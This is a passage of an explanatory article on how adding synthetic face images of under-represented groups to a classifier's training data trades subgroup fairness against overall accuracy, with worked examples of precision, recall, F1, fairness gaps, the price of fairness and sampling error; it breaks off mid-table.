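# What fairness costs in overall accuracy when synthetic images of under-represented groups are added to a face classifier's training data

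## Face classifiers, unequal training data and synthetic images

A face classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "female" or "male", an age band, a race, a hair colour or an expression. Developers build one by training a neural network on many thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. When some kinds of people are rare in those photographs, the classifier often makes more mistakes on them. One remedy is to generate synthetic pictures of these people, add them to the training data and train again. Accuracy on the rare group can then rise a great deal, while overall accuracy falls a little, stays the same or rises too. The effect on overall accuracy is hard to estimate because it depends on who appears in the data and how good the synthetic pictures are.

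### Assigning labels and matching identities

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes face classification as inferring attributes such as gender, race, age or emotion from a person's facial appearance. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) lists border control, photo tagging, driver monitoring and targeted advertising among the uses of automated face analysis, and notes that a gender classifier is often a first filter for later decisions. Social scientists also run classifiers on profile photographs to estimate who uses a website. If the classifier is less accurate for one group, the researchers miscount that group.

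In a typical classifier, an encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers that summarise the face, and a small final layer turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 for "female" yields the label "female". The classifier usually applies the same rule to every face, so retraining that helps one group can change the results for others.

Identity matching differs from classification in that the program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (Joshi, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recognising individuals from sorting people into predefined categories. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most matching algorithms varied between demographic groups. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a matching system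 trained on balanced synthetic faces that had smaller gaps between groups than its rivals but lower overall accuracy. Classifiers may show a similar pattern, but the numbers do not transfer to them, because a matcher's errors concern pairs of photographs and it has no list of labels whose frequencies extra training images could change.

### When the group is the label

A *group* here means people who share a demographic attribute such as race, sex or age band. The *label* is what the classifier outputs. A *cell* is one group combined with one label, such as blond men or non-blond women.

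In many applications, the label a classifier predicts is separate from the group whose accuracy is being compared. Bahiru and colleagues trained a gender classifier on UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 faces, and measured its accuracy by race. It correctly labelled 83.0% of White women but only 55.0% of Black women. Among men, it correctly labelled 80.1% of those who were White and 92.5% of those who were Black, so it was more likely to choose "male" when the face was Black. Because race is not one of the labels, a developer who wants to improve accuracy for Black women can add images of both Black women and Black men in a proportion that preserves the overall balance of "female" and "male" labels.

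A race classifier allows no such adjustment, because every added picture of a group is also an added example of that group's label. In *Towards Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Schaap, Kitharidis and van Stein started with a classifier trained on 4,000 real images for each of five labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. Because the classifier did poorly on the "Indian" label, they added 2,000 more Indian images, made by flipping, rotating and zooming existing photographs, and continued training. This raised the label's share of the training data from 20% to 27%. Afterwards the classifier stopped using the label "Others" at all. Schaap and colleagues blame the category, a catch-all whose members could pass for one of the other four groups, and they dropped it from later experiments. One test with such a loose category is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is. The direction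 of the effect is to be expected, though, because a classifier learns how common each label is as well as what each label looks like, and in doubtful cases it tends to choose the more common label.

Hair colour falls between the two. A hair-colour classifier does not output gender, but adding only images of blond men to its training data raises the share of images labelled "blond" as well as the share of men.

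### An audit and three collections

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial gender classifiers, prompted much of the interest in these gaps. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of parliamentarians, sorted by skin type, and found the lowest accuracy on darker-skinned women. It also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two face datasets then used as benchmarks. The accuracy figures are now out of date, but researchers still score classifiers by subgroup.

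Later work only partly supported the obvious explanation that unbalanced training data causes the gaps in accuracy between groups. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained several networks on FairFace, a collection built for racial balance, and every network still did worst on Black women. Training on skewed data widened the gaps. Adding images of a group may therefore narrow a gap without closing it.

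Most of the experiments with synthetic faces draw on CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace, and the three are unequal in different ways.

| Collection | Group or cell | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, training part | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| UTKFace, whole collection | White | 10,078 | 42.5% |
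| | Black | 4,526 | 19.1% |
| | Indian | 3,975 | 16.8% |
| | Asian | 3,434 | 14.5% |
| | Others | 1,692 | 7.1% |
| FairFace, training part | White | 16,527 | 19.1% |
| | Latino | 13,367 | 15.4% |
| | Indian | 12,319 | 14.2% |
| | East Asian | 12,287 | 14.2% |
| | Black | 12,233 | 14.1% |
| | Southeast Asian | 10,795 | 12.4% |
| | Middle Eastern | 9,216 | 10.6% |

CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "blond hair", "eyeglasses" and "male". It has no race labels, so researchers mostly use gender as the group and another attribute as the label. The cell counts in the table come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Men appear in 41.9% of the training images, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models. Men with blond hair appear in fewer than 1%, so a classifier trained on such data can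 learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair.

UTKFace covers ages from 0 to 116 and carries labels for age, gender and five racial categories. Its counts vary a little between publications. The table follows *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), which lists 10,078 White faces, while *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) lists 10,207. More confusingly, researchers often cut the dataset down to create a skew on purpose, so two results reported on UTKFace may come from quite different training sets. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, for example, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) kept 5,730 women and 636 girls but only 103 men and 934 boys.

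Kärkkäinen and Joo assembled FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces taken mainly from the photo site Flickr. They sampled country by country to stop White faces from dominating, and asked three paid online workers to judge the race, gender and age of each face. These labels may not match how the people pictured would describe themselves. The dataset is fairly even by race but less so by race and gender together, since the training part has 6,369 Middle Eastern men and 2,847 Middle Eastern women. It is not even when age is included. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted the images for 126 combinations of race, gender and age, which ranged from 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of White women in their twenties.

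### Two kinds of image generator

Nearly all recent attempts to fill such gaps use one of two kinds of generative model. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish those images from real photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator to identify more of the generated images and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. After many rounds, the generator can produce convincing faces of people who do not exist.

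To build a diffusion model, developers add random speckle to real images, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to make them unrecognisable, and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time until an image remains. A written prompt can steer the process, as in Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, credit GANs to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues and diffusion models to a 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel.

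Both kinds of generator can create a new face or edit an existing photograph, for instance to make a person look older. Joshi and colleagues call the new faces fully synthetic and the edited photographs semi-synthetic. The generators also learn from photographs, so their images of a rare group may be poor or may all look alike. The *generator error* is the difference between the distribution of generated images of a cell and the distribution of real images of that cell.

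### From counting cells to testing on real faces

Suppose a developer wants a better hair-colour classifier from CelebA. The work starts with counting cells. Two groups and two labels give four cells, and the smallest, blond men, has 1,387 training images against 71,629 for the largest. Ma and colleagues take as their benchmark what they call full balancing, which means adding images until every cell is as large as the largest one. If $n_c$ is the number of real images in cell $c$ and $n_{\max}$ the number in the largest cell, each cell receives

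$$m_c = n_{\max} - n_c$$

synthetic images. For CelebA that comes to 4,755 non-blond men, 48,749 blond women and 70,242 blond men. About 98% of the blond men in the new training set would then be synthetic, so whatever is wrong with the generator's blond men would be wrong with nearly everything the classifier learns about them. Developers can add fewer.

Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each cell with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that name the gender and hair colour. In some versions they first trained the generator further on real photographs from that cell, to bring its output closer to CelebA's style. Schaap and colleagues used StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic faces, to make 2,000 new faces for each racial label. The identity came from 200 photographs, which they merged with 10 others that provided features such as pose.

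Generated images are not labeled by hand. Each takes its label from the prompt or from the photograph that supplied its identity, so the label is wrong whenever the generator doesn't produce what was requested. To filter out such images, Basu and colleagues scored every image with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. Half of the score measured how well the image fit its label, and half measured its similarity to the average real image in the same cell. They kept the highest-scoring 75%, or 3,750 images per cell. CLIP scores can be wrong too, so filtering reduces the number of bad images but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are correct.

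The simplest way to retrain a classifier with synthetic images is to pool them with the real ones and train once. Basu and colleagues instead trained on the balanced synthetic images first, then froze the encoder and refitted only the final layer on the real photographs, because retraining the whole network on skewed data could bring the old bias back.

The last step is to test the classifier on real photographs that were not used in training. Ma and colleagues also measure fairness on the true population, whatever the classifier was trained on. A test on generated faces would partly measure how well the classifier agrees with the generator. But real test images of a rare cell are also scarce. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, and only 180 of them show blond men. A single misclassified face changes the accuracy in that cell by more than half a percentage point, and chance alone can shift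 it by about five points either way when the true figure is near 84%.

On CelebA, Basu and colleagues' best synthetic method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47.8% under ordinary training to 84.1%, but average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.4%. That average must be taken over all test images pooled together, because if the four groups counted equally, a score of 47.8% in one would keep the average below 87%. On the full test set, the 6.5-point drop means about 1,300 more wrong answers. If the worst group at the start was blond men, as their numbers suggest, the 36.3-point gain means about 65 more of them were labelled correctly.

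Those 6.5 points are a *price of fairness*, the overall performance a developer gives up, relative to a stated baseline, to reduce a stated gap between groups. The synthetic images may not have caused all of this loss, because Basu and colleagues also showed the final layer blond and non-blond faces equally often, which by itself makes a classifier more likely to answer "blond". Comparing 1,300 with 65 may also be the wrong way to count, because the ratio depends heavily on how few blond men are in CelebA's test set.

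## How subgroup changes add up to overall precision, recall and F1

An overall score counts every test image once, so a small group has little effect on it. Blond men are 0.9% of CelebA's test images, so a gain of 36.3 points among them, the same size as the gain in Basu and colleagues' worst-performing group, adds 0.33 points to overall accuracy. A loss of 0.33 points among everyone else would cancel that increase.

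That is the whole calculation for accuracy. Precision and F1 are harder to track because a group's weight in them also depends on the classifier's predictions, which change with retraining.

### Precision, recall and F1

All of these scores come from four counts. The tester picks one label, such as "female", and treats it as the positive label. A true positive (TP) is then a woman whom the classifier labels female, and a false negative (FN) is a woman whom it labels male. A false positive (FP) is a man it labels female, and a true negative (TN) is a man it labels male. From these,

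$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of women whom the classifier labels female. Precision is the share of its "female" labels that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value. With precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.2, F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary mean is 0.6. The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of men whom the classifier labels female. F1 doesn't include true negatives, so it usually changes if the tester makes "male" the positive label.

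A *pooled* score is a single score computed over all the test images. A *macro average* is the plain mean of scores computed separately for each label or group. For a race or expression classifier with several labels, macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. If the tester adds up the counts over all labels and each face has exactly one label, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, because every wrong answer is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another. If a paper reports the same figure for all three, they were probably computed this way.

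To see how groups combine, let $P_g$ be the number of real positives in group $g$ and $\hat P_g$ the number of positive answers that the classifier gives for that group. The same letters without a subscript are totals over all groups. Then

$$\text{recall}=\sum_g \frac{P_g}{P}\,\text{recall}_g,\qquad \text{precision}=\sum_g \frac{\hat P_g}{\hat P}\,\text{precision}_g.$$

Both follow from the counts, since a group's number of true positives equals $P_g$ times its recall and also $\hat P_g$ times its precision. Overall recall weights each group's recall by its share of the real positives, which the test set fixes, while overall precision weights each group's precision by its share of the predicted positives, which can change whenever the classifier does.

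Overall F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by $P_g+\hat P_g$, the number of actual positives plus the number of predicted positives in each group, not by group size or number of actual positives alone. Because these weights depend on the classifier's predictions, the groups' new F1 scores and the make-up of the test set are not enough to calculate the new overall F1.

### A worked example

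Suppose a gender classifier is tested on 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group are women, and "female" is the positive label. Before retraining, the classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on group A, and 0.70 and 0.10 on group B. The developer adds synthetic images of group B and retrains. Group B's recall rises to 0.85 and its false positive rate stays at 0.10. Group A shares the same network, and its recall falls to 0.93 while its false positive rate rises to 0.06.

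| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Pooled before | Pooled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,275 | 4,185 | 350 | 425 | 4,625 | 4,610 |
| False negatives | 225 | 315 | 150 | 75 | 375 | 390 |
| False positives | 225 | 270 | 50 | 50 | 275 | 320 |
| True negatives | 4,275 | 4,230 | 450 | 450 | 4,725 | 4,680 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.925 | 0.922 |
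| Precision | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| F1 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.778 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.928 |

Group A holds 90% of the women in the test set, so overall recall changes by 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 15 = −0.3 points. The classifier misses 90 more women in group A and finds 75 more in group B. Overall precision falls further, by 0.9 points, mostly because of 45 extra false positives in group A. Overall F1 falls by 0.6 points.

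A small part of the fall in precision occurs because group B's share of all "female" answers rises from 8.2% to 9.6%, and its precision is still lower than group A's. This effect can lower an overall score even when no group's score has fallen. For example, if group A's results had not changed, while group B's recall had risen to 0.85 and its false positive rate to 0.12, group B's precision would have risen from 0.875 to 0.876, but overall precision would have fallen from 0.944 to 0.943. F1 can fall in the same way. A small drop in overall precision therefore does not prove that the retrained classifier is less precise for any group, and checking this requires each group's own figures.

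The result reverses on a *balanced test set*, in which every group has equal weight. With A and B at half each, recall rises from 0.825 to 0.890 and F1 from 0.868 to 0.904. The plain mean of the two groups' F1 scores is slightly different, rising from 0.864 to 0.903, because it averages finished scores instead of computing one score from rebalanced counts. Both methods give the groups equal weight, so a paper that reports only "balanced F1" could have used either.

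### Measuring the gap between groups

The *recall gap* is the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. In the example it falls by 17 points, from 25 to 8. Group B's improvement accounts for 15 of those points and group A's decline for the other two.

The idea comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed two conditions. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in every group, which means a recall gap of zero. *Equalized odds* also requires the same false positive rate. To measure how far a classifier is from equalized odds, researchers often report the larger of the between-group gaps in these two rates, which here falls from 25 points to 8, or the average of the two gaps, which falls from 15 to 6.

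Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity for decisions such as loans, where one outcome is an advantage, to protect the people who deserve that advantage. A gender or hair-colour classifier has no such outcome, so the choice of positive label is arbitrary, but it affects the measured gap a good deal. If "male" were the positive label in the example, the recall gap would be 5 points before retraining and 4 after. The conditions cannot be applied to a race classifier, because everyone in a group has the same true label and no one in another group shares it. Researchers compare recall across labels instead.

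A gap between groups can also close without helping anyone. Hardt and colleagues describe a method that randomly changes some of a trained classifier's answers, at rates that depend on the person's group, without retraining the classifier. With two groups and two labels, the method has four rates to set, because each group has one chance that a positive answer stays positive and another that a negative answer becomes positive. It chooses the rates that satisfy the fairness condition with the fewest errors. It requires each person's group to be known when the classifier is in use, which is awkward when the only input is an image of a face.

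With equalized odds as the condition, the method would leave group B unchanged if applied to the example classifier before retraining. In group A, it would keep 73% of the "female" answers and change 7% of the "male" answers to "female". This would lower group A's recall to group B's 0.70 and raise its false positive rate to group B's 0.10. Overall accuracy would fall from 93.5% to 80%. Narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is called *levelling down*.

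When the condition is equal opportunity, the solution that loses the least overall accuracy would leave group A's answers unchanged and switch 83% of the "male" answers in group B to "female". Recall in group B would rise to 0.95, closing the recall gap, but 85% of the men in group B would be labelled "female", up from 10%. Overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points, to 91%, because group B is small. The method has more options when it can adjust the threshold on the classifier's score, and a developer would be unlikely to use this version. Still, the example shows why a recall gap means little without the false positive rates.

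*Worst-group accuracy* partly avoids this problem, because levelling down cannot raise it. Researchers usually compute it by cell rather than by group, taking the accuracy in the cell where the classifier does worst. In the example, the worst cell is women in group B both before and after retraining, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. But the metric doesn't reflect changes outside the worst cell, such as the fall in group A's recall from 0.95 to 0.93.

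A fourth measure, *disparate impact*, does not depend on whether the answers are right. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the rate of positive answers in the minority group divided by the rate in the majority group, and treats a ratio of 0.8 or less as a sign of bias. Before retraining, the classifier answers "female" for 40% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of exactly 0.80. After retraining, the rates are 47.5% and 49.5%, and the ratio is 0.96.

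The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators have used for hiring. Under US law, a court or regulator finds disparate impact after weighing statistical evidence and the employer's reasons for the practice. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a finding, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They add that the ratio changes if the positive and negative outcomes are swapped. In the example, if "male" is the positive outcome, the rates before retraining are 60% for group B and 50% for group A, a ratio of 1.2, which is above the threshold. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to dropping decades-old guidelines meant to help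 employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

A more basic objection for face classifiers, which Hardt and colleagues raise against every measure of this kind, is that even a perfect classifier can fail. In CelebA's training images, 24.2% of the women but only 2.0% of the men are blond, so a hair-colour classifier that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.08. The ratio is informative in the gender example only because half of each group is female.

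### Three ways to state a price

The phrase "price of fairness" comes from the mathematics of dividing goods among people, where two groups of researchers introduced it independently. *The efficiency of fair division*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, defines it as the ratio of the largest total benefit any division can produce to the largest total benefit a fair division can produce.

In one example from Caragiannis and colleagues, two people share a cake. The first values only one part, say the chocolate, while the second places 73% of the cake's value on the chocolate and 27% on the rest. Their total value is highest, at 1.27, if the first person gets all the chocolate and the second gets everything else. If fairness requires that each person receive at least half of what the whole cake is worth to them, the second person also needs about a third of the chocolate, and the total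 falls to 1.18. The price of fairness is the ratio of the first total to the second, about 1.07, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no two-person case has a higher ratio under that rule. With many people, the worst-case ratio grows roughly as the square root of their number.

This ratio can never be less than 1, because the best of all divisions is at least as good as the best fair one. Work on classifiers also uses the term "price of fairness", but it starts from whatever classifier the developer had, which is seldom the best possible one. Retraining can therefore improve the overall score and make the price of fairness negative.

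Three versions of the price are useful for classifiers. If $S_0$ is the overall score of the baseline and $S_1$ the score after retraining, the price as a difference is $S_0-S_1$ and as a ratio $S_0/S_1$. The exchange rate is the number of points that the subgroup gains for each overall point lost. In the worked example:

| Overall score | Difference, in points | Ratio | Group B's gain in the same score | Exchange rate |
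|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.30 | 1.003 | 15.0 | 50 |
| F1 | 0.58 | 1.006 | 9.4 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 1.009 | 2.0 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same retraining, yet the exchange rate ranges from 2 to 50, so a claim such as "fifty points gained for every point lost" can't be interpreted without knowing which scores it compares. The rate also becomes unstable as the overall loss approaches zero. If the retrained classifier had found seven more women in group A, the recall loss would have been 0.16 points and the rate 94. When the overall score rises, the rate is meaningless. The plain difference is the safest of the three measures, provided the subgroup's gain is reported with it. For Basu and colleagues' CelebA result, the exchange rate is 5.6 points of worst-group accuracy gained per point of average accuracy lost.

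Any measured change in overall performance depends on the baseline. Suppose the developer had first trained the network on only real images, showing it those of group B more often, and had reached a recall of 0.93 on group A and 0.78 on group B. Overall recall would then be 0.915. The classifier trained on synthetic images has an overall recall 0.3 percentage points lower than the original classifier's, but 0.7 points higher than this simpler alternative's. The first comparison shows how much overall recall fell when the gap between groups was narrowed, and the second shows what the synthetic images add beyond repeating real ones.

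The make-up of the test set matters just as much. If group B holds a share $s$ of the women in it, retraining changes overall recall by

$$-2(1-s)+15s=17s-2$$

points. The change is negative when $s$ is below 11.8% and positive above that. For F1, with half of each group still female, the turning point is about 16%.

| Group B's share of test faces | Change in overall recall | Change in overall F1 |
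|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| 10% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 14% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 25% | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| 50% | +6.5 | +3.5 |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a share of 14%, recall rises slightly and F1 falls slightly. In practice, the share that matters is the one in the *deployment mix*, the proportions in which groups and labels occur where the classifier is used. A public test set may have very different proportions. CelebA's, for example, reflect which celebrities had their photographs online.

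The loss in F1 also depends on how common the positive label is, even when every group keeps its share. Suppose only 10% of the faces in each group are positive, as might happen with a rarer attribute such as eyeglasses, and leave all the recalls and false positive rates as they were. Overall recall still falls from 0.925 to 0.922. But false positives come from a much larger pool of negatives, so precision falls from 0.651 to 0.615 and F1 from 0.764 to 0.738. F1 drops by 2.6 points instead of 0.6. An F1 loss measured on one label or dataset therefore can't be applied to another without the underlying rates.

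### The Pareto frontier and the avoidable part of a price

Some of the overall loss may come from the fairness goal itself, and some from an inefficient way of pursuing it. To separate the two, we can imagine plotting every classifier a developer could train by its recall gap and overall score. A classifier is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other classifier improves one of these measures without worsening the other. A classifier off the frontier has a larger gap or a lower score than it needs to have.

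In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) studied the best accuracy a classifier with two labels can achieve at a given level of fairness, and what kind of classifier achieves it. An ordinary classifier compares the probability of the positive label with the same threshold for every image. Menon and Williamson proved that, for the fairness measures they studied, the best classifier uses a threshold that varies from image to image. A developer can therefore estimate the probabilities first and then adjust the thresholds for fairness.

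They also showed that the size of the trade-off depends on how closely the probability of the label tracks the probability of belonging to the group. In CelebA, for example, blond hair is so strongly associated with gender that a flawless classifier has a disparate impact ratio of 0.08. Raising the ratio to 0.8 lowers accuracy on the training images by at least 7.3 points, because it means labelling about 11,800 non-blond men blond. Adding better pictures would not reduce that loss, which follows from the measure and from who is in the data. If blond hair were equally common among men and women, a flawless classifier would meet the 0.8 threshold with no loss of accuracy.

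A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues stress, so if a photograph contains enough information to determine its label, equalized odds need not reduce accuracy in theory. Real networks are imperfect because their data and training are limited. The useful frontier between accuracy and fairness is therefore the one for classifiers that a developer could actually build, and it moves outward as data and methods improve.

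The price can be broken up accordingly. Let $S^*(g)$ be the highest overall score that an attainable classifier can have with a gap no larger than $g$. If the original classifier has score $S_0$ and gap $g_0$, and the retrained one has $S_1$ and $g_1$, then

$$S_0-S_1=\underbrace{S^*(g_0)-S^*(g_1)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{S^*(g_1)-S_1}_{\text{avoidable}}-\underbrace{S^*(g_0)-S_0}_{\text{slack in the baseline}},$$

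where the slack, $S^*(g_0)-S_0$, is subtracted as a whole. The unavoidable part is how far the best attainable score falls between the two gaps. The avoidable part is what a better retraining would have saved at the same gap. The slack is how far the original classifier was below the best one with its own gap, and it makes the measured price look smaller. A badly trained baseline can hide a real cost entirely.

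Nobody knows $S^*$ for a face classifier, but a developer who trains several versions can set a lower bound on the avoidable part of the loss. Suppose one version in the worked example had used fewer or better synthetic images and reached an F1 of 0.931 with the same 8-point gap. At least 0.25 of the 0.58 points lost would have been avoidable. A study that tests a single recipe measures the loss from that recipe, which may be well above the loss that fairness requires.

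When the gap is used as an axis, levelling down can look efficient. Suppose the axis shows the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates instead of the recall gap alone. The randomised classifier with equalized odds and 80% accuracy then counts as efficient, because it has a gap of zero and no other classifier in the example matches that. Caragiannis and colleagues call a division Pareto efficient if no other division is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Applying this definition to classifiers, with each group's accuracy on its own axis, rules out the randomised classifier because the original is better for group A and equal for group B. The retrained classifier is still efficient, because it is better than the original for group B, though worse for group A.

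### Sampling error

All these figures come from a limited number of test photographs, and another sample of people would have given slightly different ones. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For a recall of $r$ measured on $n$ positives it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With a recall of 0.70 on 100 positives, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.79. Group B has 500 positives in the example, so its standard error is only 2.0 points before retraining and 1.6 after. The 15-point gain is far larger than these errors.

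The overall loss of 0.3 points in recall is smaller than the standard error of the overall recall, which is about 0.37 points for a recall of 0.925 on 5,000 positives. If the developer had tested the two classifiers on separate sets of faces, a difference this small would be no evidence of a real change.

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, reasoning that samples give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. Test sets with rare cells don't meet that condition. Feldman and colleagues note that their ratio doesn't reflect statistical significance either. In the worked example, the ratio of 0.80 before retraining has a standard error of about 0.03, so another sample might well have given 0.77 or 0.83, on either side of the threshold. But the difference between positive rates of 40% and 50% is about six standard errors, and any ordinary significance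 test would detect it.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If ten cells each had 100 test images and a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 80% by chance alone. Retesting that cell with new images would then seem to show an improvement, even though the classifier had not changed. This effect gets stronger as testers divide people more finely by race, sex and age.

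Both classifiers normally label the same photographs, so developers can compare them more precisely with a *paired test*, such as McNemar's test, than with two separate standard errors. A paired test uses only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, so the rest add no noise. If $b$ images go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the net loss is $b-c$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}$.

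In the example, the retrained classifier correctly identifies 15 fewer women overall. The standard error of that loss is at least 12.8, its value if the classifiers disagree as little as possible, with 90 women lost in group A and 75 gained in group B. The loss is therefore at most 1.2 standard errors, too small to tell from chance. For group A alone, the loss of 90 has a standard error of only 9.5 if no woman there went from wrong to right. Even if 190 women went from right to wrong and 100 went the other way, the loss would be more than five standard errors. The overall change is hard to detect because two real changes nearly cancel, so it doesn't show that retraining left group A unharmed.

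Overall accuracy, which includes the 45 extra false positives, falls by 60 correct answers in 10,000. If the classifiers disagreed on only 210 images, the fewest possible, that drop is about four standard errors. If they disagreed on more than 900, it is under two. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the two accuracy figures, so a paper that reports a small overall change should also report that number. There is no equally simple formula for the standard error of a change in F1. Testers usually use the bootstrap, which means drawing thousands of new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and computing the difference in F1 each time. Drawing within each cell keeps the mix of people fixed.

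A paired test compares two finished classifiers, so it cannot show whether repeating the same training procedure would give the same result. Training starts from random numbers and processes the images in random order, and synthetic images also vary from one batch to the next. Measuring this variation requires repeating the whole procedure, for both the baseline and the retrained classifier, with different *seeds*, the numbers that set these random choices. If overall recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, then with five runs of each classifier the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.25 points, and a loss of 0.3 points could still be chance. About 15 runs of each would reduce the standard error to 0.15 points. If every run uses the same synthetic images, however, the measured variation doesn't include the differences between batches of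 synthetic images.

More training runs don't make up for a small test set. If CelebA's 180 test photographs of blond men happen to be unusually easy, ten classifiers tested on them will all score too high.

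## Why adding images of one group changes results for the others

A classifier learns how often each label goes with each kind of appearance. When a developer adds images of group B, those proportions change wherever group B's faces resemble group A's, and the retrained classifier changes its predictions for everyone with that appearance. Group A's results can therefore change even though the developer added only images of group B.

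Ma and colleagues analysed this effect for two groups and two labels. Their four cells are A+, A−, B+ and B−, where the letter stands for the group and the sign for the label. For a smile detector, B+ contains the smiling people of group B. Group B has the lower recall. The classifier receives only the photograph, not the person's group.

Much of the analysis concerns an ideal classifier. It gives every possible photograph a score equal to the proportion of such photographs in the training population that carry the positive label, and it predicts "smiling" when the score is at least 0.5. No real network is this accurate, but an ideal classifier never errs for lack of data, so any change in its predictions after retraining must come from the new mix of images. Ma and colleagues attribute group B's lower recall to two features of the mix. The positive label may be rarer in group B, or group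 B may be smaller.

### When the label is rarer in one group

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of each group, and half of group A but a fifth of group B are smiling. The odds of a smile are 0.5/0.5 = 1 in group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in group B, so the odds ratio between the groups, OR, is 4. To give B the same proportion of smiling photographs as A without deleting anything, the developer has to multiply B's smiling photographs by 4, from 200 to 800.

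Now consider all the training photographs that look much like one particular face, and let $w$ be group B's share of the smiling ones among them. The new images multiply that share by OR and leave everything else as it was. The number of smiling lookalikes grows by a factor of $(1-w)+\text{OR}\,w$, the number of non-smiling ones stays the same, and the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by

$$\log\bigl(1+(\text{OR}-1)\,w\bigr).$$

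With OR = 4 and $w$ = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 2.5. A face that scored 0.35 had odds of 0.54. It now has odds of 1.35, which is a score of about 0.57, so the classifier labels it as smiling.

| B's share of nearby smiles, $w$ | Odds multiplied by | New score of a face that had 0.35 | Lowest old score that now counts as smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
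| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The shift depends on what a face looks like, not on the person's group, so a member of group A whose photograph resembles those of smiling people in group B gets the same increase as they do. A's results change because the two groups overlap in appearance. If a person's group could be identified perfectly from a photograph, $w$ would be 1 for every face in B and 0 for every face in A, and A's results would not change.

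The formula also shows where the loss in precision comes from. Suppose a test set has the same mix as the original collection and contains 200 faces that scored 0.35, all of them in a region where $w$ is 0.5. Since the ideal classifier's scores are true proportions, 70 of these people are smiling, 35 from each group. The other 130 are not, and say that 50 of them belong to A and 80 to B. If these are the only answers that change, the results might look like this:

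| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Pooled before | Pooled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 425 | 460 | 120 | 155 | 545 | 615 |
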